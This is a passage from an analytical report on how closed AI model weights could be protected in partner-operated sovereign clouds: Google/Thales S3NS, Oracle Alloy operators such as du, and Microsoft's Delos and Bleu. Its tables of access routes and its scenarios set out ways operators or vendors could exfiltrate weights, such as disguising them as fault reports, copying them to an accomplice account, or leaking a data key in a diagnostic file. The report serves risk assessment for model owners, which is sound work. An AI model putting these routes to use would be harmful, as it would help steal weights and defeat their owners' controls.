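PREMI3NS is isolated but not air-gapped, because it connects to Google through a boundary proxy. Before the S3NS design was qualified, Forrester described it as completely disconnected from the internet and the public cloud, which can't be literally true of the link to Google. Google has a different product for customers who want no connection at all.

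The fourth part is local staff, who handle everything from guarding the building and replacing disks to answering customers' calls. Google Cloud says that "standard Google operators have no direct access", though the word "standard" leaves some room for exceptions. Patience writes more simply that Google personnel have no access to PREMI3NS.

The last part, the inspectability platform, combines the logs of the security-critical systems with those of Google's other software and searches them for anomalies. S3NS controls the first set of logs itself, so if Google's software read a file without logging it, the key system might still have a record of the request for the key. S3NS uses its own monitoring center and that of Thales. Having two centers helps against a dishonest employee, but less against a decision made higher up, since both belong to the same group.

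### How an update gets in

If Google repaired a fault in its storage service, it would install the new version directly in its own cloud. In France, according to Vuillard in the Thales article, the new version goes through the following steps.

1. S3NS intercepts the update, presumably at the boundary proxy, and diverts it to a quarantine environment. This is a second cloud with no customer data in it.
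2. Automated tools open each binary. A binary is a program in the form that a processor runs, a long string of machine instructions that people can't easily read. The tools work backwards from the instructions to find out what the program does, which engineers call reverse engineering, and check the result against a list of security criteria.
3. S3NS observes how the new version behaves and compares it with the previous one. If the repaired storage service began to contact an unfamiliar address, for instance, the difference should show.
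4. S3NS decides whether to allow the update. If it does, its own staff install it in the production environment, where the customers are.

The comparison in step 3 lets S3NS concentrate on what changed. Cloud software is far too large for anyone to understand from scratch each week, but most of a new version is identical to the old one.

S3NS updates five million system components a year, or about 13,700 a day. If its nearly 200 employees checked them all by hand, each would have to examine almost 70 a day. Thales doesn't define a component, and the figure may count the same program once for every machine it runs on. Even so, automated tools must do nearly all of the checking, with people looking at what the tools flag. It is unclear how likely such a review is to miss a hidden change, and the same uncertainty applies to any partner-operated cloud.

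Latombe had raised this difficulty in 2022. There was talk at the time of a three-day gap between a release on Google's public cloud and its arrival at S3NS, for security checks. Latombe objected that three days would be far too short if Google delivered several months' work by hundreds of engineers at once, and asked what would protect customers from back doors. The government's reply covered shareholdings and the qualification process but didn't answer the question about the code.

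New services take longer to arrive than updates. Google delivers a service to the S3NS infrastructure, S3NS trains its staff and assesses the service's security, and ANSSI qualifies it before customers get it. S3NS chief executive Cyprien Falque told Patience that this used to take about six months, but that as of March 2026 the company expected it to take about one, thanks to a quicker procedure agreed with ANSSI. Patience warned that complicated services, including AI, could lengthen the wait again.

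A shorter delay helps customers and speeds up security fixes. It has both benefits and risks for an owner of model weights, because some of the time saved might otherwise have been spent inspecting the code. Falque attributes the shorter delay to the qualification procedure, not to lighter inspection.

### Built from source, or taken apart?

Google and S3NS seem to contradict each other about the software. Google Cloud writes that local operators "build all components directly from source", which means turning the readable code that programmers write into binaries. If S3NS built everything this way, it would know what was in each binary and would hardly need to take Google's binaries apart.

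The two companies are most likely describing different software. Google's statement appears under the heading of security-critical systems, so "all components" probably means all components of those systems: identity, authentication and the roots of trust. S3NS reads and builds these itself. The rest of the cloud, which is much larger, arrives from Google as finished binaries that go through the quarantine.

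Vuillard adds that S3NS has access to Google's source code and uses it to audit the software and hardware layers in depth. But Google could in principle show S3NS clean source code and deliver a binary built from different code. S3NS could rule that out by building the program itself and comparing the result with Google's binary, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose for the software that handles weights. Neither S3NS nor Google describes doing this for the whole platform, and reverse engineering is a weaker substitute.

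If this reading is correct, S3NS builds the system that releases keys, so Google would find it hard to tamper with that system. Google probably builds the hypervisor, which is the more dangerous of the two once a model is in use and its weights are unencrypted in memory.

### AI services and the wait for Gemini

Customers of PREMI3NS can already run AI models. In March 2026 PREMI3NS offered machines with NVIDIA H100 chips, on which customers could install models in containers. Patience calls this functional but limited. The French quantum computing company Alice & Bob, which had four of its roughly 15 internal services running there, liked the speed of the chips but complained that they come only in groups of eight, which is expensive for small jobs.

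An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, which is too little for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least three such machines, each holding part of the weights. The owner of a model that size would have to protect all of them.

S3NS planned to add the core of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, in the second half of 2026. The plan included a catalog of models, a registry for customers' own models, a workbench for developers and a service that answers queries. The catalog was to start with open models only. Patience asked about Gemini, Google's closed model, and was told it would come later.

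The Gemini models still hadn't arrived by late November 2026, when Bada wrote that they were due to follow and that Gemini 3 and 4 already appeared in the platform's documentation. The documentation shows that Google and S3NS have prepared for the models, but not that the weights are on French machines.

Open models present no custody problem, so Gemini would be the first real test of the arrangement. Google would own both the technology and the weights, and it would have to leave those weights on machines it can't log in to. The delay may come from worry about that, or from the time needed for development and qualification. Worry alone is unlikely to explain it, because Google already offers Gemini on servers in customers' own data centers.

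Confidential VMs, Google's virtual machines with encrypted memory, are the protection Google would most want, but in March 2026 they were also still awaiting SecNumCloud qualification, which S3NS expected by the middle of the year. So was Admin Access Transparency, which, judging by Google's similar service in its public cloud, shows customers what administrators have done. It isn't clear from Patience's list whether the Confidential VMs include the H100s, as they would have to in order to protect a language model's weights.

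Other companies are starting to bring their own AI products to PREMI3NS. The Paris taxi company G7 is testing a voice agent for its drivers and an assistant for its office staff, and plans to host both there, according to Le Monde Informatique's *G7 choisit le cloud SecNumCloud de S3NS*. BlackLine, an American maker of accounting software with AI agents, will also offer its platform on PREMI3NS. Thales is the first customer, and its digital services division will install and run the software, according to a press release in Begeek's *BlackLine fait son entrée sur le marché européen du cloud de confiance* (2026).

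Thales has two kinds of access under BlackLine's arrangement. Its subsidiary S3NS runs the cloud, and another Thales division administers the program that runs on it. If an AI laboratory made the same deal, Thales employees could have administrator accounts on the model service. They might then be able to copy the weights with ordinary commands, without going through the hypervisor. Encrypted memory wouldn't stop them, because it protects a program from the machine's administrator but not from the program's own administrators.

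### The German region

Thales and Google are extending the arrangement to Germany. In March 2026, Patience reported that a German region was in development and that its operating arrangements were still under discussion. Google Cloud now names Thales as its partner there and lists the region as in preview, a trial stage before general release. Bada reports that the software already runs in three data centers near Berlin. The applicants filed their compliance documents with the German cybersecurity agency on 1 October 2026 and expect certification in early 2027.

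Falque had told Patience that SecNumCloud covers everything other European qualifications require. The separate German application suggests that the French certificate isn't enough by itself to persuade German buyers.

In Google's general design, the local partner has exclusive control of the roots of trust, and only authorized local personnel handle keys. In Germany that partner is Thales. Its position would be much stronger than that of T-Systems in Microsoft's trustee cloud, because Thales would run the machines as well as control the keys.

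Google says the staff are hired under local jurisdiction, so German law would apply to them and to the buildings. But the parent company, Thales, is French and would still answer to France. A laboratory that kept its weights near Berlin would have to consider what both governments could ask of the operator, while one in Paris would only have to consider the French government.

### Who could reach weights on PREMI3NS

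The table shows how each of the seven ways of reaching weights applies to a closed model on an ordinary PREMI3NS machine, where memory is not encrypted and the keys are in the cloud's own key system. Most entries are inferences from the design, since neither company has published an analysis of this case.

| Way to reach the weights | S3NS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | Open to staff who can use the key | Closed |
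| Reading a running machine's memory | Open to staff who control the hypervisor | Closed, except through altered code |
| Touching the hardware | Open | Closed |
| Sending a software update | Open: S3NS decides what to install and builds the security-critical parts | Open only if the change passes the quarantine |
| Abusing sign-in or key systems | Open: S3NS runs them | Closed |
| Using a support session | S3NS staff provide the support | No direct access, but fault reports may go out |
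| Serving a legal order | S3NS can comply with a French order | Google has little to hand over |

S3NS staff could therefore reach the weights in several ways, and on an ordinary machine only the company's internal rules and monitoring would stop them. ANSSI's audits make it more likely that those rules exist and are followed. But ANSSI designed the examination to protect customers' data and guard against foreign governments, so an auditor may not object if a properly screened French administrator can read a machine's memory from an isolated computer in Paris.

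Google's only remaining route is to hide a function in its code, which would have to pass through the quarantine and then get the weights out. The boundary proxy makes the second step hard. If the function disguised the weights as fault reports and sent one gigabyte a day, it would need more than four years to move 1.56 terabytes. It might be quicker to copy the weights into the account of an accomplice, an ordinary PREMI3NS customer who could download them like any other file. The proxy wouldn't screen that transfer, because it screens traffic with Google and not with customers, but the monitoring centers might detect it.

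An American legal order would add little to the technical access Google already has. According to Patience, S3NS management said it would refuse any request from a foreign government, and Google cannot access the data by itself. However, SecNumCloud protects against non-European law, so it does not stop a French court or ministry from making S3NS hand over what its staff can read.

Outsiders might also get into PREMI3NS through Google or S3NS. Strubel told the inquiry that attackers increasingly enter through their victims' suppliers, including cloud and maintenance firms. Someone who broke into Google's build systems would still have to get past the quarantine, so the inspection protects weights from Google's intruders as well as from Google. But someone who took over an S3NS administrator's account would already be inside PREMI3NS.

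A laboratory could close most of the gaps in the S3NS column by encrypting memory, including on the graphics chips, and managing its own keys outside PREMI3NS. It would have to check attestations against the chipmaker's certificates, because S3NS controls the cloud's own roots of trust and could use them to vouch for a machine it had altered. French customers might object because the laboratory could then turn the model off.

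## Oracle Alloy and its partner operators

Oracle Alloy is a complete Oracle cloud that another company houses in its own data center and sells under its own name. These partners include telecom companies in the Gulf and IT firms in Japan. They have less control over Oracle than S3NS has over Google. S3NS must approve anything that passes between its cloud and Google's, while an Alloy partner must give Oracle a permanent connection and may not restrict it.

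### What a partner buys

When Oracle launched Alloy in October 2022, it offered partners more than 100 cloud services to resell (Oracle, 2022). It now offers more than 200, from rented servers and databases to AI tools. The partner puts its logo on the website, sets prices and discounts, signs the contracts and sends the bills. It can also add its own services or connect special hardware such as a mainframe.

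According to Oracle's product page, customers deal with the partner, which in turn deals with Oracle. An AI laboratory that rented machines in an Alloy region would therefore sign with the partner, such as a telecom company, and might have no contract with Oracle for that region.

The smallest region fills three server racks and grows as customers use more. The partner supplies the building, power, cooling, network lines and guards. Oracle supplies nearly everything else, including the partner's billing software.

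Oracle also sells the same three-rack installation as Dedicated Region. A single organization uses it for its own work, and Oracle installs, patches and monitors it, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview*. An Alloy partner sells to many customers and does part of the operating work.

It is hard to tell how large that part is. In a 2026 brochure, Oracle promises partners "full operational, admin, and commercial control". But its technical overview of Alloy describes an "Oracle-managed cloud foundation" with a partner-managed layer on top for business and customer relations. In Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness*, a guide for both Alloy and Dedicated Region, the customer looks after the building while Oracle "delivers and operates the cloud platform" inside it.

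People in this business use "operate" loosely. At the 2022 launch, an executive of Nomura Research Institute (NRI), a Japanese IT services company, said the platform under two of NRI's financial applications was "provided by Oracle and operated by NRI". That platform was a Dedicated Region, the product that Oracle operates. Both descriptions could be true if NRI ran the applications and Oracle ran the machines.

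The contract presumably settles who does what, and its terms may differ between partners. In a post comparing its products, Oracle offers Alloy partners support "to run and operate the region", so some may leave most of the work to Oracle. The document that lists each side's obligations in detail goes only to customers, before they sign.

### Who does which job

Oracle's product page has the clearest public description of how Oracle and the partner divide the work. The partner's staff can answer customers' first calls and handle standard tasks "such as basic patching and service updates". They can rely on Oracle for troubleshooting, nonstandard upgrades, outage repairs and problems that the partner can't solve.

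The table covers the other tasks. Entries marked "DR" are based on details Oracle has published only for Dedicated Region. They are a guide to Alloy, which uses the same equipment, but an Alloy contract could set different terms.

| Task | Alloy partner | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Building and entry | Provides guards, cameras and door controls | Sets the requirements and reviews the site |
| Hardware repair | Gives access to the equipment (DR) | Finds and fixes faults (DR) |
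| Routine patches | Can install them | Writes and supplies them |
| Nonstandard upgrades | Can leave them to Oracle | Carries them out |
| Outage repair | Monitors the services | Resolves what the partner can't |
| Escalations | Passes them on | Takes them |
| Identity | Manages its own staff's accounts (DR) | Manages its engineers' accounts |
| Keys | Role in running the key system not specified | Supplies the key system, role in running it not specified |
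| Logs | Customers see activity in their own accounts | Records and analyzes its engineers' access |
| Customer support | Answers first | Helps with difficult cases |

Hardware repair matters for the custody of model weights. In a Dedicated Region, the servers stand in an "Oracle secure area". Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ* describes the equipment there as Oracle-owned and Oracle as responsible for repairs, data destruction and audits of the area. Oracle is less clear about who owns the equipment in Alloy, though its site requirements for both products refer to "Oracle-occupied space".

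Oracle's *Access Control* requires at least three layers of security on the way into that space and two forms of identification at each door, preferably a badge and a fingerprint or similar. The customer's contract determines who may enter. If Alloy follows Dedicated Region's pattern, the partner controls entry and Oracle's technicians do much of the work inside. A partner's employee who wanted to remove a disk might then need a reason to be there, but the partner would also run the cameras.

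### How Oracle's engineers connect

An Alloy region must have an internet connection because Oracle "uses it to operate, monitor, and manage the region remotely", according to Oracle's architecture guide. The standard design has two circuits of 10 gigabits per second, and either could carry the weights of a very large model in under half an hour.

Normally the region connects directly to internet providers, and Oracle's network operations center manages the connection. A partner can instead supply the connection itself, with its own firewall. The partner can then block traffic to and from its customers as it likes, but must let all of Oracle's management traffic through. When Oracle announces changes to the list of addresses the firewall must allow, the partner has 72 hours to apply them.

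The firewall would still be useful to a weight owner. Oracle forbids the partner to block or alter management traffic, but the partner could still measure its volume. It could probably notice a terabyte leaving for Oracle's addresses, even if encryption hid the contents. If Oracle manages the connection, the partner may not know how much data was sent.

The region also needs a separate emergency line that engineers can use when the main connection fails. The line leads to a hardened server from which Oracle can reach the routers at the edge of the network. Customers' files are on other machines, so the line is a less direct route to model weights.

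Oracle (2024) describes in a security paper how its staff sign in. The paper treats Alloy regions as built on the same principles as the rest of Oracle's cloud. An engineer connects through a private network with a physical security key and needs specific permission from "authorized persons" to enter the part of the cloud where the core services run. The engineer then goes through a bastion, a guarded server that is the only entrance to the machines behind it. Oracle logs the access and periodically reviews who still needs it.

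Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security* adds that access to Dedicated Region through the bastion expires after a set time and covers only the machines needed for the task. These limits are sensible, but Oracle sets them for its own employees. Neither document gives the local company a role in approving individual sessions. In Microsoft's German cloud, T-Systems approved and monitored such sessions. Oracle has a product for approving its engineers' access, Operator Access Control, but made it for other services.

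According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region*, a guide to its identity system, Oracle loses access to the console after handing over the environment, and a Dedicated Region customer can delete the remaining accounts of Oracle employees. But the staff roles in that console cover orders, bills, spending limits, capacity and the administration of other users. Deleting an Oracle account there doesn't close the bastion, which engineers use to reach the machines. According to the Dedicated Region security guide, the customer's security staff should send Oracle a ticket of the highest severity if they notice a suspicious user.

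Support tickets are impractical for stealing a model's weights because Oracle limits each attachment to 10 megabytes, and Kimi K3 would need 156,000 attachments. A data key, however, would easily fit in one. If a diagnostic file contained a data key, the recipient could decrypt the weights without permission from the key system, but would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. Oracle's *AI Innovation Needs a Sovereignty Strategy* lists model files, logs and support conversations among the things that need clear rules on access and movement.

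### A local control plane with remote staff

Oracle puts each Alloy deployment in its own "realm", a group of regions whose customer accounts don't work in any other realm. Customers' content can't move between realms either. The control plane is almost certainly in the partner's data center. Oracle says this is true of Dedicated Region, whose infrastructure Alloy shares, and according to its security paper, identity, key management and storage services are inside each region. Software in Dubai would therefore carry out an instruction to start a server there.

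The people who look after that software can be elsewhere. In a white paper on sovereign clouds, Oracle (2024) describes a global team that provides operations and support to both its public and its dedicated regions, and it classes Alloy as dedicated. The paper describes special staffing for some other products, such as Oracle's EU Sovereign Cloud, whose support and data center staff must live in the EU. The paper includes no equivalent rule for Alloy, though a partner might negotiate one.

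A realm therefore isolates customers and their files much more than it restricts the engineers who maintain it, because those engineers get access through the management connection.

### Refusing updates and cutting the connection

Partners have some control over new software. Oracle said in its 2022 announcement that they could require particular versions and decide when to update, and when it first made Alloy available, it wrote that they can control "patching, upgrades, and rollbacks". A partner can apparently postpone an update, or return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

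A partner that postpones an update still doesn't know what is in it. S3NS takes Google's programs apart before installing them, but Oracle does not mention a comparable inspection, or a right to the source code, in its public descriptions of Alloy. A partner could wait to see whether other regions had trouble with a new version, which would expose an ordinary bug but not a function written to act only in that partner's region.

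The arrangement for Dedicated Region is even weaker. Oracle's *Change Management* promises 15 days' notice of known disruptive changes, and customers learn of other changes through announcements. The page mentions no right to refuse any of them. Dedicated Regions receive thousands of updates, so even a customer with such a right would struggle to use it often.

Alloy can't run permanently disconnected, because the network circuits "must remain active for service delivery and region operations". In an earlier post, Oracle wrote that it designs each region to be self-contained and operated independently, so a short disconnection might not stop customers' machines. Oracle's architecture guide doesn't say how long a region could run disconnected.

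For customers who want an air gap, Oracle sells Cloud Isolated Region, which has no link to the internet or to Oracle. Oracle lets a partner operate one and says it can be as small as three racks. Disconnection would end Oracle's remote sessions and remove the easiest way to send a terabyte of data abroad. But the owner of the model weights could no longer release keys over a network from its own country. It would have to place a key system inside the region, within the partner's reach, or send somebody with a key whenever a server restarted.

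### The operators

Alloy has partners in at least five countries. The table gives the latest status that Oracle or the partner has announced.

| Operator | Country | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NRI | Japan | Launched by July 2025 |
| Fujitsu | Japan | Named by Oracle as an operator in March 2025 |
| TEAM IM | New Zealand | Launched by July 2025 |
| Polo Strategico Nazionale | Italy | Launched by July 2025 |
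| du | United Arab Emirates | Open since July 2025 |
| e& enterprise | United Arab Emirates | Announced in October 2025 for early 2026 |
| stc | Saudi Arabia | Planned, opening date unclear |

Polo Strategico Nazionale, which runs cloud services for the Italian public sector, is the European example. The list of launches by July 2025 comes from Oracle's post about du (Oracle, 2025). An earlier version of the product page, online in March 2025, also lists Fujitsu.

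It is unclear whether the Saudi telecom company stc has opened its Alloy cloud. According to the product page, stc "will make sovereign cloud services available", but Oracle's comparison of its products, written no earlier than the end of October 2025, includes stc among Alloy's success stories. The two don't necessarily conflict, since Oracle could count a customer as a success before its cloud opens.

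The United Arab Emirates has two competing operators. Oracle (2025) announced that e& enterprise, part of the telecom group e&, would sell OneCloud to government bodies, regulated industries and other businesses. A weight owner that distrusted one Emirati operator could approach the other, but both would answer to the same government and run the same Oracle software.

### A model in du's data center

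The telecom company du serves nine million consumers and more than 100,000 businesses. It announced its plan to use Alloy in June 2024, at an AI event under the patronage of Dubai's crown prince, and opened the du Tech National Hypercloud on July 2, 2025. The cloud's customers are mainly government bodies in Dubai and the Northern Emirates, though Oracle says private companies can use it too.

The machines are in du's own liquid-cooled data centers, and du (2025) advertises the latest GPUs. Data Center Dynamics reported before the launch that du would also draw on Oracle's collaboration with NVIDIA.

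Suppose a ministry in Dubai wants to use a closed American model and insists on running it in du's cloud. Neither company has announced such a deal, but Oracle's documentation makes it possible to work out how one would operate.

The laboratory would sign a contract with du and receive an account in du's realm. It would upload the encrypted weights to the region's storage, put the master key in Oracle's Vault key service, and start a GPU server to load the model. Nobody at du or Oracle would need to do anything by hand up to this point.

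When du's staff install a routine patch for the software that manages the servers, they need some administrative access, but Oracle hasn't published how much. They might have full control of each server, which would let them read the weights from memory. Or they might start the update from a tool that Oracle wrote, with no way to run other commands.

Then the patch causes an outage that du's staff can't fix. They escalate it to Oracle, and an engineer connects through the bastion to the affected servers. If Oracle follows its global staffing model, the engineer may be in another country. Oracle grants the engineer permission, and du's firewall has to allow the connection. If the repair requires control of the software beneath the laboratory's virtual machine, the engineer could read the virtual machine's memory too.

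If the fault is in the hardware, a technician has to go to the rack. In a Dedicated Region, Oracle would do this work and du would open the building. Oracle normally puts a discarded disk in a locked bin in the same hall until somebody demagnetizes and shreds it. The disk's contents are encrypted, so a technician with access to the running machine is the greater risk.

The ministry might also want the machines in its own building. Oracle now lets partners sell Reserved Regions, which serve one customer and can be installed in that customer's data center. The partner still operates the region, and the absence of other tenants reduces the risk of an intruder breaking out of a neighboring account. But the ministry's guards and facility staff would have access to the building that holds the weights, so the laboratory would have one more organization to vet.

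### Which models run in Alloy regions

Alloy customers can rent GPUs and install a model themselves, or use OCI Generative AI, Oracle's ready-made service for running models. Oracle's announcement about du includes both options, but neither it nor du's own announcement names any models. In another 2026 brochure, Oracle promises partners "LLM platforms" in equally general terms. These announcements don't establish that any closed model has run inside an Alloy region.

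The size of the catalog doesn't help either. Oracle says du's customers get more than 200 services, while du counted more than 150 at the opening. The companies may count differently, or some services may have been added later. Oracle advises Dedicated Region customers to check which services their region has, and an available service might still offer fewer models than it does elsewhere.

It is also unclear where every query goes, but OCI Generative AI most likely answers from machines in du's data center. If du's cloud sent a ministry's question to a model in one of Oracle's public regions, the question would leave du's realm, and Oracle says that customers' content can't do that. According to the 2026 brochure, partners can also keep AI models within local jurisdictions. Customers could still write a program that queries a foreign model over the internet, but that model's weights wouldn't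 be in Dubai, so they wouldn't need protection there.

A laboratory that rents GPUs to run its closed model controls the operating system and the program that loads the weights. If it instead supplies the model through OCI Generative AI, it presumably has to give the weights to Oracle, whose engineers maintain that service. Those engineers would then administer the program, as Thales is to do with BlackLine's software, so the laboratory would also need to control which versions of the program could get the key.

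### What du and Oracle could reach

The next table applies the seven ways of reaching weights to the simpler case, in which a laboratory rents an ordinary virtual machine with GPUs and keeps its master key in the region's Vault. Most entries are inferences, because Oracle hasn't published an analysis of this case for Alloy.

| Way to reach the weights | Alloy partner | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | Unclear: depends on its access to the storage and key services | Probably open to engineers who maintain both services |
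| Reading a running machine's memory | Open if its staff control the servers they patch | Open to engineers who control the servers |
| Touching the hardware | Controls the building, access to the racks depends on the contract | Open to technicians who repair the machines |
| Sending a software update | Can delay or reverse Oracle's updates | Open, with no inspection described |
| Abusing sign-in or key systems | Unclear: the documented console roles are mostly commercial | Open to engineers with access to these systems |
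| Using a support session | Requests help but isn't shown to control the session | Open |
| Serving a legal order | Can comply as far as its own access allows | Can comply as far as its own access allows |

Most of the uncertain entries are in the partner's column. Du's staff may be able to reach almost nothing, because Oracle keeps the servers' administrator accounts and du handles only the billing. Alloy would then in effect be a Dedicated Region sold by a local company, and the laboratory would mainly have to trust Oracle. Du may instead have the full control advertised in the brochures, in which case the laboratory would have to trust both companies. Before sending any weights, the laboratory should ask which du employees can run their own commands on a server that hosts customers' virtual machines.

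Oracle's column would hardly change. Oracle writes the software, can connect remotely and handles the faults that nobody else can fix. This is roughly the reverse of PREMI3NS, where the local operator has most of the access.

The laboratory could better protect its weights by keeping its master key outside the region. Oracle offers an external key service built with Thales, the parent of S3NS. Oracle's white paper lists the service for public regions, the EU Sovereign Cloud and Dedicated Region, but doesn't list Alloy. Even with that service, the running machine would remain exposed.

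Confidential computing would deal with that if it covered the GPUs. In February 2024 Oracle offered it only on servers with AMD EPYC processors, which are CPUs, not GPUs. Oracle may have extended it since, but a laboratory would need to confirm that any newer version was available in du's region and not only in Oracle's public cloud.

As a partial safeguard, the laboratory could rent a "bare metal" server from Oracle, which is an entire physical server for one customer. No hypervisor runs beneath the customer's software, so nobody can use one to read the software's memory. The laboratory could encrypt the disks itself and send the key from its own system each time the server started.

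But the laboratory would be sending the key to a machine it couldn't fully check. Every server has firmware, the basic software that starts the hardware, and altered firmware could copy the key or the weights. Oracle fits its servers with a component that wipes and reinstalls the firmware before each new customer. That protects the laboratory from changes made by the previous tenant, and perhaps by du, but Oracle decides which firmware the component installs. Without attestation, the laboratory would have to trust Oracle about what the server was running.

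## Delos, Bleu and OpenAI for Germany

Microsoft leaves more to its European partners than Oracle seems to leave to an Alloy partner. Its Azure and Office software runs in two national clouds, Delos in Germany and Bleu in France. In each, a local company is responsible for running its own infrastructure. In its earlier German cloud, Microsoft ran the machines itself under the supervision of T-Systems.

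OpenAI plans to offer its models to German civil servants on Delos. If its closed models run there, their weights will be on machines that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft operates.

### Delos and the people who run it

SAP, the German business software company, founded Delos to sell Microsoft's services to federal, state and local government. In September 2024 Delos signed final contracts with Microsoft and with Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann media group. According to Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024), Delos owns the infrastructure, is responsible for the platform and licenses its products to customers. Microsoft supplies the technology. Arvato's staff run the platform day to day, so an owner of model weights would have to vet both Delos and Arvato, whereas with S3NS it would have to vet only one company.

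Delos wants to process classified government documents, so German secrecy rules require a German operating company and security-cleared German staff. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, also requires all of the administration's data to be processed in Germany.

BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* draws on SAP's press releases to trace the construction. Delos opened an operations center for more than 60 people near Gütersloh in September 2025 and another with 80 workplaces near Leipzig in January 2026. Staff there monitor and manage the cloud, while the servers are in data centers whose addresses Delos doesn't publish. An Arvato administrator who could read a server's memory might therefore never enter the building that houses it, and a technician who could remove a disk might have no administrator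 account. It isn't clear how strictly Delos separates those jobs.

Delos is physically separate from Microsoft's own cloud, and Microsoft takes no part in running it, according to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*. Microsoft supplies only software and updates and so has no legal right to the data, according to heise online's *Despite dependency and data protection risks*. However, in a reply to the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state government described Delos as essentially a Microsoft offering with German operating structures.

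Both descriptions are fair. Microsoft's administrators have no accounts on the machines, but Microsoft writes nearly everything that the machines run.

### What the German authorities check

Cloud software normally sends its maker telemetry, which is automatic reports on faults, speed and usage. According to european.cloud, BSI monitors and controls the telemetry and other traffic that leaves Delos, and the authorities audit Microsoft's updates. In France, S3NS does this work itself, and ANSSI audits S3NS once a year.

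BSI's role could help an owner of model weights in two ways. First, to steal the weights, a hidden function in a Microsoft update would have to get through a government audit and then send out a terabyte of data without BSI noticing. Second, BSI would also be watching Arvato, so someone outside the operating company should notice an unusually large transfer, though not weights carried out on a portable drive.

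Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough these checks are. Arvato Systems' *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) describes Microsoft's technology as tested and approved by BSI, but Arvato has an obvious interest in saying so, and approval of a technology doesn't show how closely anyone examines each new version. The checks also have a small drawback for the weight owner, because an agency that inspects outgoing fault reports can read whatever is in them, which could include a fragment of memory or a data key.

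According to european.cloud, Delos can keep working without updates in a crisis, but it is unclear what will happen when something breaks. If Microsoft's engineers help with repairs, Delos is less separate from Microsoft than it looks. Otherwise, Arvato's staff have to repair a very complicated system they didn't write.

Delos is behind schedule. In 2024 it expected to offer its first Azure services for evaluation in the first half of 2025 and Office 365 in the second. BTW Media reports that its data centers were still in final preparation for production in January 2026. In May, the Staatstheater Stuttgart, a state theater, began a pilot with Office 365 and some Azure services. *Delos Cloud*, by SVA, an IT company that became a Delos partner in 2026, describes the platform as "currently being evaluated" by ministries and state administrations. Delos therefore has users, but it isn't clear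 that any large government body depends on it yet. Customers will pay 15 percent more than Microsoft's German list price, about the same surcharge as at S3NS.

### Bleu

The telecom company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini each own half of Bleu, so Microsoft has no stake in it. They created the company in January 2024, after the European Commission cleared the venture. Orange then announced the start of sales, before the cloud was available.

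According to *Cloud de confiance*, Orange Business' migration guide for prospective customers, Bleu has two data centers in France and plans two more, all separate from Microsoft's Azure regions. Bleu's employees work around the clock from sites in the Paris region and near Rennes. They repair the hardware, run the services, manage the networks, watch for intruders and answer customers, whereas Delos and Arvato divide this work between them.

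Orange says that Microsoft "does not have access to the service platform or customer data" (Inside Telecom, *Microsoft Shows Limits of EU's 'Sovereign Cloud'*). Microsoft could not give the French Senate a comparable guarantee about data in the clouds it runs itself. According to Orange Business, a customer that uses both Bleu and Microsoft's public cloud has to administer its accounts in each separately, which suggests that Bleu has its own control plane.

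Bleu's handling of updates and telemetry is less clear than that of S3NS or Delos. Bleu presumably inspects Microsoft's updates and filters outgoing telemetry to meet SecNumCloud's requirements, but a weight owner would need to see the procedure.

*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that Bleu reached general availability in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. It is uncertain whether Bleu has its SecNumCloud qualification. Orange Business described the application as in progress, and the general release doesn't settle the question because ANSSI decides on the qualification separately. If ANSSI hasn't yet granted it, French public bodies that must keep sensitive data in a qualified cloud can't use Bleu for that data.

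Other software companies are already preparing to use Bleu. SAP, which owns one of the two Microsoft-licensed clouds, launched its French sovereign cloud in partnership with the other, Bleu, in March 2026 (SAP, 2026). Snowflake, an American data company, announced that it intends to put its platform on Bleu, including its AI service Cortex, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance : Snowflake se rapproche de Bleu et d’Orange Business* (2026). Cortex gives Snowflake's customers elsewhere a choice of open and closed models. If Snowflake offered the closed models from inside Bleu, their owners would have to decide whether to trust Bleu's administrators with the weights.

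| | Delos | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | SAP | Orange and Capgemini |
| Technology owner | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Daily operation | Arvato Systems | Bleu |
| Customers | German public sector | French public bodies and companies in sensitive fields |
| Microsoft's updates | Authorities audit them | Procedure unclear |
| Outgoing telemetry | BSI monitors and controls it | Procedure unclear |
| National agency | BSI sets requirements and takes part in the checks | ANSSI decides on SecNumCloud |
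| Status | Pilots in 2026 | General availability in October 2026, qualification uncertain |

### The emergency right to Microsoft's code

In November 2025, at a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, SAP announced two agreements for Delos, one with Bleu and one with Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) links the Microsoft agreement to American sanctions against an international court in The Hague. European governments had begun to worry that an American order could cut off their software.

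The agreement with Microsoft applies if a non-European government restricts Microsoft's services for particular European customers. Delos would then have the legal right to obtain and use the Microsoft cloud code it needed to provide those services itself, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which often leaves details for later. It is unclear whether "code" means readable source code or finished programs, and whether Delos would already have a copy when the restriction took effect. If Delos had to fetch the code from an American server after an American order, the right might be of little use.

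If Microsoft stopped supplying updates, customers already on Delos would notice little at first, since Microsoft doesn't run their machines. The lack of updates would become a problem later, though with source code Delos could try to write its own security fixes.

Customers of Microsoft's ordinary cloud would have to move to Delos. Arvato Systems, which runs Delos, warns that a large administration would need a long time to move, perhaps longer than its old systems remained available, and that Delos offers only some of Microsoft's services. Arvato calls the agreement a "theoretical safeguard" whose practical terms are still undefined. Its doubts are more convincing because it would gain from new customers moving to Delos.

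The agreement gives Delos no right to any AI model's weights. Azure's code creates virtual machines, stores files and checks passwords. Weights are separate files, so Delos could not rebuild an OpenAI model from that code. OpenAI owns its models' weights and isn't a party to the memorandum.

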